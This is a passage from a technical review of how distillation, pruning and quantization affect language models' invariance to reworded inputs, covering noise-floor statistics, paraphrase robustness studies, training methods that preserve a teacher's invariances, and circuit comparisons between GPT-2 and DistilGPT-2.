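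Kostić and colleagues make a similar comparison for reworded text. They replaced words with synonyms in SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage. The average word-overlap score fell by 3.4 points, but a score that gives credit for paraphrased answers fell by only about 1.8. The two scales aren't equivalent, so this doesn't mean that half the loss was spurious.

The scoring method matters even more when comparing a large model with a small one. If the small model ignores the requested answer format more often, a strict scoring program will make it look less invariant than it is. Reading a sample of the answers marked as changed for each model will reveal the problem.

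### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the rate at which a model's answer changes when the input stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured it as a control for counterfactual prompting, which means changing one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, to see whether the output depends on it. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 100 medical cases, asking three yes-or-no questions about each. Each model answered every version of a prompt ten times.

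For each case, they pooled the ten answers to the original and the ten to the changed version, shuffled them, and divided them into two new groups of ten. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the real groups differed more than nearly all the shuffled ones, the change had an effect beyond noise.

Changing the patient's gender shifted both models' answers by almost the same amount when they were asked whether the patient could manage at home. The effect was statistically significant only for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose noise floor was less than half the smaller model's. Noise in a small model's answers can therefore hide a shift that would be clear in a large model.

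A tester can use the same data to compare rates. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a model gives answer $k$ to the original question, and $q_k$ the probability that it gives that answer to the reworded one. Let $D_{oo}$ be the chance that two answers to the original differ, $D_{rr}$ the chance that two answers to the reworded question differ, and $D_{or}$ the chance that one answer to each differs. Then

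$$D_{or}-\frac{D_{oo}+D_{rr}}{2}=\frac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the rewording leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The formula requires repeated answers to both versions of the question. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time to the original question and 90% of the time to the reworded one. Two answers to the original differ 32% of the time, two answers to the reworded question differ 18% of the time, and an answer to the original differs from an answer to the reworded question 26% of the time. Subtracting the average of the two noise floors, 25%, from 26% gives an effect of 1 point, whereas subtracting only the original's noise floor would give −6 points.

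The next table gives invented results for a large and a small model on 200 questions, with ten answers to each version.

| | Two answers to the original differ | Two answers to the rewording differ | One answer to each differs | Excess over the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 4% | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Small model | 16% | 18% | 20% | 3 points |

After rewording, the small model's answer differs twice as often as the large model's, but most of those differences would have occurred without it, and the rewording itself affects the large model more. A user who asks each question once will still notice the full 20%, so the tester should report it alongside the excess. The excess gives little weight to small shifts in probability because the formula squares them. An excess of three points could mean a complete change of answer on 3% of the questions, or a shift in the probability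 of an answer from 50% to 67% on every question.

These rates describe each model separately. To measure shared invariance, the tester can take a model's most common answer in a batch of five runs as its label. Suppose the large model has the same label for both versions of 180 questions, and the small model keeps its own label on 153 of those, so Hard-SCoPE is 85%. The tester then compares two batches of five answers from the small model to each original question, and finds the same label on 166 of the 180, or 92%. About half of the 15-point shortfall is therefore noise. The batches need to be the same size because the most common answer is more stable in a larger batch.

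Many testers, including Kostić and colleagues, instead set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. This removes most of the random variation but hides how close the model was to answering differently. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49% will answer "yes" every time, even though almost any rewording could change the answer.

Comparisons between different kinds of rewording should also control for the size of the edit, because larger edits have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of words or word fragments that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama's flip rate on the question about managing at home rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore compared each targeted change with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. Of 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 had effects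 above the noise floor, but 12 of those were statistically indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing. A team that finds a small model more sensitive to slang than to synonyms should check whether its slang versions changed more words.

### Estimating hidden probabilities

Rawal and Toneva faced noise and missing probabilities when they tested OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which are now long out of date. Their reference model was GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and they used 100 sentences that it classified with 96% accuracy. They asked each InstructGPT model for the sentiment of every sentence several times, without giving it any examples. They took the most common answer as the sentence's label and the share of runs with that answer as the label's probability.

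Two of the models, text-curie-001 (roughly 6.7 billion parameters) and text-davinci-001 (roughly 175 billion), were both 94% accurate. Rawal and Toneva report that the larger one shared substantially more of GPT-2's synonym invariance, so equally accurate models again differed in how much invariance they shared. With only 100 sentences, a Hard-SCoPE of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between these models mean little.

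Rawal and Toneva also compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. The two had similar accuracy, Hard-SCoPE and agreement with GPT-2, but text-davinci-003 had a clearly higher Soft-SCoPE. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning and text-davinci-002 on example answers. Rawal and Toneva suggest that reinforcement learning may retain more invariances. None of these models had learned from GPT-2, so the result is about shared invariance, not inheritance.

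Another possible explanation is the estimation method. Suppose a model gives the same label with probability 0.90 before and after a synonym change, and the tester samples ten answers to each version. The two estimates will differ by an average of 0.10 by chance. If the reference's probabilities don't change, the average Soft-SCoPE weight is 0.90 instead of 1, using the same decay as in the earlier examples. For an equally invariant model with probability 0.99, the average weight is about 0.98. If text-davinci-003 was more confident, it would therefore have scored higher even if it was no more invariant.

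Taking more samples reduces this error slowly. With 100 answers to each version, the first model's weight would rise to about 0.97. A tester can also calculate Soft-SCoPE between two batches of answers to the unchanged input, which shows how much noise alone lowers the score. Rawal and Toneva acknowledge that other ways of estimating the probabilities might change their findings.

### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

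In another experiment, Rawal and Toneva avoided sampling by using each model's list of probabilities for the next word or word fragment as its output. They compared DistilGPT-2 with the reference model it was distilled from, GPT-2, without fine-tuning either, and used the same film reviews as base inputs. DistilGPT-2 shared more of GPT-2's invariance to synonyms than of its invariance to typos, as DistilBERT had with BERT.

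They measured agreement by cosine similarity because requiring the same top word would be too strict when a language model's vocabulary contains many near-duplicates. If one model gives "film" a probability of 0.5 and "movie" 0.4, and another reverses them, their top words differ but the cosine similarity of those two pairs of numbers is 0.98. Cosine similarity only partly solves the problem, since it still treats "film" and "Film" as unrelated vocabulary entries.

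The experiment tests whether a teacher and its student share invariances, but it has no comparison student trained without the teacher, so it can't show what distillation contributed. It also covers only the next word after a film review. Two models can assign similar probabilities to the next word and still write different answers, because each word they choose affects the ones that follow.

### Recent tests across model sizes

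Newer studies cover much larger models, but they mostly measure how well each model performs on reworded questions. Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models with between 0.3 billion and about 235 billion parameters. They either substituted synonyms or changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, changing the structure lowered accuracy by an average of 1.64 points, compared with 7.72 for synonyms. The difference was smaller on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with free-text answers.

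When the wording changed, larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and points lost, but they tended to lose less on SQuAD and AMEGA. Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably more robust.

The MMLU correlation is misleading, however, because weak models have few points to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost only 0.9 points. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points, or 17% of its 55-point lead over guessing. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.1 points, or 21% of its 38-point lead, so the larger model was slightly more robust by this measure. Gemma-3 models with 27 billion and 4 billion parameters both lost about 18% of their leads.

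These results measure each model's stability separately, and only through net changes in accuracy. Kostić and colleagues used a significance test that requires counting the answers that became wrong and those that became right, so their records could also show which questions each model changed on. A tester could use those records to score shared invariance for any two of the 23 models.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, looked at each question separately. Two language models paraphrased multiple-choice questions, and ten models answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. This gave three accuracies per question, one for each wording. Choi's consistency score, XParaCon, is based on their standard deviation:

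$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SD}_i\Big)$$

Here $\text{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation for question $i$, and $n$ is the number of questions. The score rises by one point each time the average deviation halves. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 scored 2.19 with 8 billion parameters and 3.22 with 70 billion, which correspond to average deviations of 22 and 11 percentage points.

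That comparison is biased against the smaller Llama. Choi kept only questions that this model had answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings, so its answers were bound to look inconsistent. The other families show the effect of size better. The deviation fell from 16 points in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 11 in the 24-billion one, and from 14 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 11 in the 30-billion one.

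The smaller Qwen3 model was more consistent than the larger one on mathematics questions, with a deviation of 4.5 points against 6.1. Choi suggests that distillation from stronger models may explain the smaller model's good results, but did not test it against its teacher. XParaCon measures each model's stability separately, and a model can score well by being consistently wrong. Mistral-7B was only 34% accurate on the mathematics questions, yet it scored higher for consistency than Llama-3.1-8B, which was 74% accurate.

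### Pruning, quantization and distillation

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared three kinds of compression. Pruning removes weights, and quantization stores them at lower precision. The distilled models began as cut-down versions of a larger model, which then served as their teacher. The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the table gives some of the scores as a percentage of the original model's. Robustness combines performance on noisy inputs and on unfamiliar kinds of data, and safety covers resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and unnecessary refusals.

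| Compression | Llama robustness | Llama safety | Qwen robustness | Qwen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 84 | 101 | 97 | 77 |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 99 | 98 | 102 | 93 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 97 | 84 | 103 | 87 |
| Distillation, fewer layers (Minitron) | 84 | 86 | | |
| Distillation, narrower layers (Minitron) | 79 | 84 | | |
| Distillation (Low-Rank Clone) | | | 102 | 72 |

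Quantization preserved robustness well in both models, while distillation results ranged from 79 to 102. The two distilled Llamas and the distilled Qwen were made with different methods and from different original models, so the table can't show whether the method or the original model caused the difference.

Across all 17 compressed models, robustness rose and fell with general performance, so a low robustness score may partly reflect a model that has become worse at the tasks in general. Safety had almost no correlation with general performance (rank correlation −0.04).

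These scores measure each model's stability separately, so they don't measure whether the models share invariances. The distilled models would suit a proper inheritance test because their teachers are publicly available. The independent student would be the same cut-down network, trained on the same text without the teacher's outputs.

### Refusals in compressed models

A compressed model can lose safety behaviour while its writing remains good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six small models and storage formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. No version stored at about five bits or more showed this pattern.

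Kadadekar used the requests in their original wording, and the safety tests in *UNICOMP* include jailbreaks, which are deliberate attacks. Neither study measures whether a compressed model still refuses a request after it has been harmlessly reworded.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded safety-related prompts but didn't compare compressed models with their originals. It asked models to make decisions such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Across 262 prompts, with four answers to each version, rewording caused no reliable shift in the overall choices of four models. Individual choices could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

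Refusals are also hard to recognise. Kadadekar found that the versions that lost the most refusals tended to begin their remaining ones in more varied ways, so a program that searches for stock phrases could miss some. A safety classifier may not do better. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), rewording a refusal changed its Llama Guard 3 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by more than 0.9 for at least one prompt, although the average score for each wording stayed near 1.

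A tester could measure shared invariance by rewording harmful requests and keeping those that the original model refuses in both wordings. Of 100 such requests, suppose the compressed model refuses both versions of 70, answers both versions of 18, and refuses only one version of the other 12. Hard-SCoPE is 88%, because it counts the 18 requests answered in both wordings as invariant, along with the 70 refused in both. The 70% refusal rate is more useful for a safety decision.

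## Why invariances are lost, and training meant to keep them

Distillation constrains the student only on the distillation data. Many different students can match the teacher on all of those inputs and still respond differently when an input changes, so a student can lose an invariance without making any error that the training could correct. Researchers call this problem underspecification, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it makes models in general harder to trust.

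### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a teacher scores film reviews only by whether the reviewer uses words of praise ($x_1=1$) or criticism ($x_1=-1$). Its score is $2x_1$, and it labels a review positive if the score is above zero. A second cue is the final punctuation, either an exclamation mark ($x_2=1$) or a full stop ($x_2=-1$). In the distillation data, every review with praise happens to end in an exclamation mark and every critical one in a full stop. The table gives the scores of three possible students.

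| Review | Teacher | Student A: $2x_1$ | Student B: $x_1+x_2$ | Student C: $2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, "!" (in the data) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Criticism, "." (in the data) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Praise, "." (new) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Criticism, "!" (new) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

All three students match the teacher perfectly in training. But the teacher ignores punctuation, and student C changes its label whenever the punctuation changes. Neither more reviews of the same two kinds nor a larger student would fix this.

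Adding one review with praise and a full stop would help. If a student's score has the form $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, the three reviews give three equations, and the only solution is the teacher's rule ($w_1=2$, $w_2=0$, $b=0$). Ojha and colleagues make the same argument for any linear model with $m$ inputs, where $m+1$ sufficiently varied examples are enough to recover the teacher's weights.

Correct labels would not be enough, because a label gives only the sign of the score. A student with the score $x_1+x_2+1$ would label all three reviews correctly but would still label a critical review positive if it ended in an exclamation mark. The teacher's exact scores can therefore convey an invariance that the labels don't.

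Real networks have millions of weights, so the data never determine them all. The training process then determines which of the students that match the teacher on those data emerges. It tends to favour whichever cue is easiest to learn, a tendency called simplicity bias.

### Three cues in one image

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, studied the problem with images that contained planted cues. They treat each input as the product of underlying factors $z$, such as an object's shape and its background, which a process $g$ turns into an image. A model $f$ uses the mechanism $I$, a set of factors, on that image if

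$$f(g(z'))=f(g(z))\quad\text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I=z_I$$

The output stays the same as long as the factors in $I$ do, no matter how the others change. A mechanism lists the factors the output depends on, and the model is invariant to all the others. The full set of factors always satisfies the definition, so the informative mechanism is the smallest set that does.

To find a model's mechanism, a tester changes one factor at a time and checks whether the output changes. Wu and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes leave both models' outputs unchanged. The tester should also change factors together, because single changes can miss factors the model uses. For example, a model that outputs "cat" when either the shape or the background suggests a cat will still output "cat" if only one of them is changed.

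Each image in their main dataset joins a small photograph to a picture of clothing with the same class number, so every truck, for example, appears with the same type of garment. A box of random pixels also covers part of the photograph, in a position that depends on the class. The photograph, the clothing and the box can each reveal the class, and Wu and colleagues made seven datasets by including one, two or all three of these cues. They trained students for all 49 combinations of a teacher's dataset with a student's, using three distillation methods and three random seeds for each method. They then tested every student on all seven datasets, because a student that does well when only the box is present, for example, shows that it learned to use the box.

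The teachers and students were all ResNet18s, so a lack of capacity can't explain what the students lost. The students learned only from their teachers' outputs, without the correct labels.

Students trained by ordinary distillation showed a strong simplicity bias. When both datasets contained the box, they learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and neglected the photographs. Their teachers had the same bias, so here the students faithfully copied a poor mechanism. Other students learned a cue that was missing from their teacher's data. If the distillation images contained both the box and the clothing, a teacher that relied only on the box could still label them, and the student could learn to use the clothing from those labels. Like student C, it then matched the teacher's answers for a different reason.

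A second experiment varied how often the cues agreed. The inputs were strings of bits, and the correct answer was whether a certain group of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Checking a separate, shorter group gave the same answer in some share of the distillation examples, which provided an easy shortcut. The teacher had learned only the hard rule. Students needed more training to learn that rule as the shortcut became more common, but they always learned it unless the shortcut worked in every example. As in the film-review example, the result depended on the examples where the shortcut failed, and a modest number of these were enough if training continued for long enough.

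### Matching slopes and features

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the distillation loss:

$$\lVert J_S(x)-J_T(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of slopes, each measuring how quickly one output changes as one input number changes. In the film-review example, the teacher's slopes are 2 for praise and 0 for punctuation. Student A has the same slopes, student B has 1 and 1, and student C has 0 and 2. The penalties are therefore 0 for A, $1^2+1^2=2$ for B and $2^2+2^2=8$ for C. The penalty distinguishes these students, which ordinary distillation could not do on the original two kinds of review.

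Matching slopes is nearly the same as matching outputs on many slightly altered copies of each input. Suppose a developer adds a small random number to every input value, with an average of zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the two models' outputs on $x$ already nearly match, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_S(x+\varepsilon)-f_T(x+\varepsilon)\rVert^2\approx\lVert f_S(x)-f_T(x)\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert J_S(x)-J_T(x)\rVert^2$$

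where $\varepsilon$ is the added noise. The last term is the Jacobian penalty, so a student that minimises it responds to small changes as the teacher does. The constraint applies only close to each input. Moving a box across a photograph changes many pixels by large amounts, and replacing "film" with "movie" is also a jump. The penalty also carries little information where the teacher is almost certain, because its probabilities then barely respond to anything.

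Jacobian matching had subtle effects in the image experiments. Students became less likely to learn cues that only the distillation data contained, and more likely to learn cues that the teacher knew but the distillation data lacked or only partly contained. Their outputs moved closer to the teacher's when both datasets had the same cues, but further away when the cues differed. The benefit was clearer in the bit-string experiment, where students learned the hard rule in fewer steps.

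Contrastive distillation, which makes the student's late-stage features for an image resemble the teacher's, had a stronger effect. It sharply reduced the use of the box when only one of the two datasets contained it, and it gave the lowest KL divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs. But it lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues stoped all training after a fixed number of passes. They expect longer training to remove this drop in accuracy but did not test this. The low divergence may also be less impressive than it looks, because a low-confidence student can have low divergence and still change its labels often.

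*HARD* (2023) goes further by training the student on images altered by an additional network, which learns with a loss that favours alterations to which the teacher is invariant. Training switches from this network to the student when the student's errors on the altered images exceed a set level, and switches back once the student has improved enough. The method resembles Rawal and Toneva's search for pairs, but is used for training instead of testing. Because the student was trained on these kinds of change, a tester would need to check it on others.

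### When matching outputs is enough

Wu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the colour experiment, in which students picked up some of a teacher's colour invariance just by matching its outputs on unaltered photographs. Ojha and colleagues found an even clearer case of such transfer with handwritten digits. They trained a teacher on grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, but distilled students using only the grey digits.

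To compare each student with the teacher, they repeatedly picked three images and blended them in many proportions. They measured how much the two networks' predictions on the blends overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Similarity to the teacher | Grey digits | Coloured backgrounds | Photographic backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent student | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Matched output probabilities | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
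| Copied intermediate features | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The students hardly differed on the grey digits, but on coloured backgrounds, which no student had seen in training, the two best distilled students resembled the teacher much more than the independent student did. Comparing the students only on the distillation data would have missed nearly all of this transfer.

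The data probably explain most of the difference between the two sets of experiments. The grey digits had no easy shortcut like Wu and colleagues' box, which always agreed with the other cues in the data that contained it. Ordinary photographs also separate colour from class to some extent, because a collection with both red and blue cars works like the extra film review.

Architecture matters too, since Ojha and colleagues saw much weaker transfer from a transformer to a convolutional network. But a difference in architecture can't explain why invariances were lost in Wu and colleagues' experiments, because their teachers and students had the same architecture. Which layer the student copies may also matter, because students that copied the teacher's deeper layers were more stable under colour changes than students that copied a middle one.

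Even without a planted shortcut, transfer from teacher to student is unreliable. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text, and found that transfer was often marginal and varied between datasets. Raising the distillation temperature reduced transfer significantly.

### Weighting examples by the teacher's stability

*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) proposes Invariance-Weighted Distillation, a method for language models. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or data from a different source than the training data.) The method adds reworded examples, which can separate cues that usually occur together, and makes the student rely less on the teacher where the teacher's answers are unstable.

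First, GPT-4.1-mini writes up to five new versions of each training example, for example in a different style or sentence structure. The new versions keep the correct answer but not always the meaning. In one, "The film was absolutely wonderful" becomes "The product was absolutely excellent". The teacher then processes all $K$ versions, including the original, and the method calculates the average disagreement $D_i$ between pairs of its outputs and a weight $w_i$:

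$$D_i=\binom{K}{2}^{-1}\sum_{u<v}d\big(\hat y_i^{(u)},\hat y_i^{(v)}\big)\qquad w_i=e^{-D_i/\tau}$$

Here $\hat y_i^{(u)}$ is the teacher's output on version $u$ of example $i$. The distance $d$ depends on the task; for question answering, it is one minus the word overlap between two answers. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls and is separate from the distillation temperature.

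Six versions make 15 pairs. Suppose the teacher gives the same answer to five versions of a question and a slightly different answer to the sixth, and the two answers have a word overlap of 0.85. Five pairs have a distance of 0.15, so $D$ is 0.75/15, or 0.05. On another question, the teacher gives one answer to three versions and an entirely different answer to the other three. Nine pairs have a distance of 1, so $D$ is 9/15, or 0.60. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 within each training batch. The table shows the result for a batch containing only these two examples.

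| | $D$ | Weight, $\tau=1$ | Rescaled | Weight, $\tau=0.1$ | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable example | 0.05 | 0.951 | 1.27 | 0.607 | 1.99 |
| Unstable example | 0.60 | 0.549 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

At the default $\tau$ of 1, the stable example counts 1.7 times as much as the unstable one. At 0.1, the teacher's output on the unstable example hardly counts at all. The total loss is

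$$L=(1-\lambda)\sum_{(i,k)}H\big(y_i,\,p_S(x_i^{(k)})\big)+\lambda\sum_{(i,k)}\tilde w_i\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(x_i^{(k)})\,\|\,p_S(x_i^{(k)})\big)$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is version $k$ of example $i$, $\tilde w_i$ is the rescaled weight and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The weight applies only to imitating the teacher, so on unstable examples the student learns mainly from the correct answer. MORPH, the method for code models, instead trains the student to give the teacher's original output on both versions. Invariance-Weighted Distillation keeps the teacher's changing outputs as targets and reduces their influence.

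Kannangara and Dutta also prove that, under certain assumptions, the weighting reduces the share of the training signal that comes from the teacher's reactions to wording. One is that the teacher's instability on an example is unrelated to how far the student still is from the teacher's average output. This may fail on hard examples, where the teacher could be unstable and the student still far from that average. Also, if a teacher relies on a shortcut that none of the rewordings disturbs, it will look perfectly stable and its output will get full weight.

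### Accuracy gains, mostly from the added versions

Kannangara and Dutta tested students from two model families, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5, on four tasks. Their method scored highest on 15 of 16 out-of-distribution tests. It beat ordinary distillation by an average of 4.34 points on inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and 14.94 on question answering.

They also distilled students on the same reworded examples with equal weights, which separates the effect of the weighting from the effect of the extra data. The table shows average out-of-distribution gains over ordinary distillation, calculated from their published scores.

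| Task | Added versions, equal weights | Added versions, weighted | Difference due to weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | +2.60 | +4.34 | 1.74 |
| Question answering | +14.48 | +14.94 | 0.46 |
| Finding names | −0.62 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| Sentiment | −2.71 | +0.63 | 3.34 |

Nearly all the gain on question answering came from the added versions. On the last two tasks, the added versions alone made students worse, but weighting more than made up for the loss. The sentiment result warrants caution because Kannangara and Dutta changed both $\tau$ and the distance measure for that task to get better results.

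Weighting had little effect on question answering partly because of the choice of $\tau$. At a $\tau$ of 1, the weights were so similar that 5,000 question-answering examples were equivalent to about 4,750 equally weighted ones. In a smaller experiment, lowering $\tau$ from 30 to 0.1 raised the score on one question-answering test from 35.5 to 45.3.

The added versions also lowered scores on new questions from the same source as the training data, from 70.6 to 51.4 for the DeBERTa student and from 75.5 to 48.8 for the Qwen student. Scores fell about as much for the students with equal weights. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the added versions moved the training data away from the original distribution. The students may also have become less likely to leave a question unanswered, which would lower their scores because the original data include questions with no answer. That change could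 raise scores on tests where most questions have an answer, without making the students more invariant. The added versions may also have helped by giving the students more training steps, because each pass covered up to six times as many examples.

All these gains are in accuracy or word overlap with the correct answer. The paper measures the teacher's invariance to set the weights but never measures the student's, so it does not show whether the students share more of the teacher's invariances. A tester could check this by computing Hard-SCoPE for the weighted, equally weighted and ordinary students on reworded examples that none of them trained on.

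### Circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Two studies examined the internals of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 to see what distillation preserves. A circuit is a small group of a network's components that together perform a task. Many components are attention heads, which move information from one word to another. GPT-2 has 12 layers and DistilGPT-2 has six, with 12 heads in each layer.

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2 with its distilled student, DistilGPT-2, on two circuits that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2. One circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, worse than guessing between the two names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that DistilGPT-2 may favour whichever name appears more often,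 but did not test this. They found no head in DistilGPT-2 that copies the right name to the end of the sentence, as GPT-2's "name mover" heads do.

The other circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. DistilGPT-2 mostly kept this ability, with 87.3% accuracy compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 does an important part of the comparison. Head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2 attended to the words in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.945.

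Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit within the student's depth. They offer this only as a candidate explanation, since they studied two circuits in one pair of models. The student's comparison head may be a copy of GPT-2's that survived training. DistilGPT-2's developers initialized the model from every other layer of GPT-2, so about half of GPT-2's upper layers were probably in the student from the start, under lower numbers. This explanation is simpler than Faumi and Sumanathilaka's account, in which the head moved to a lower layer during distillation.

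Results from Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, support this reading. They studied how the same two models continue a series of numbers, and matched heads with similar roles:

| Role | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | Loss when disabled, GPT-2 | Loss when disabled, DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the end | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
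| Finds the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The head numbers match in every row, which would be unlikely if the student had rebuilt these functions from scratch. Haskins and Adams also found that DistilGPT-2 failed on the name task, but they found a head that loosely matched a name mover, though it attended much more weakly to the right name.

The last two columns show how much of the model's preference for the correct answer disappeared when Haskins and Adams disabled each head. The student depended far more on individual heads. Some of this is expected because a model with half as many layers has fewer components to share the work. If the work were spread evenly, the average loss per component would roughly double. The measured average loss was 4.0 times as large in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2, 2.7 times in DistilBERT as in BERT, and 2.6 times in a 4-billion-parameter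 Llama as in its 8-billion-parameter teacher.

Haskins and Adams take this as a sign that students are more fragile, but a model that is fragile when a head is disabled may not be fragile when an input is reworded. A student can also lose a circuit and keep an invariance. For example, if DistilGPT-2 wrongly answered "John" whether the pair went to the shop or the market, it would still be invariant to the location. Neither study included a six-layer model trained without the teacher, so the differences could come from having fewer layers rather than from distillation.
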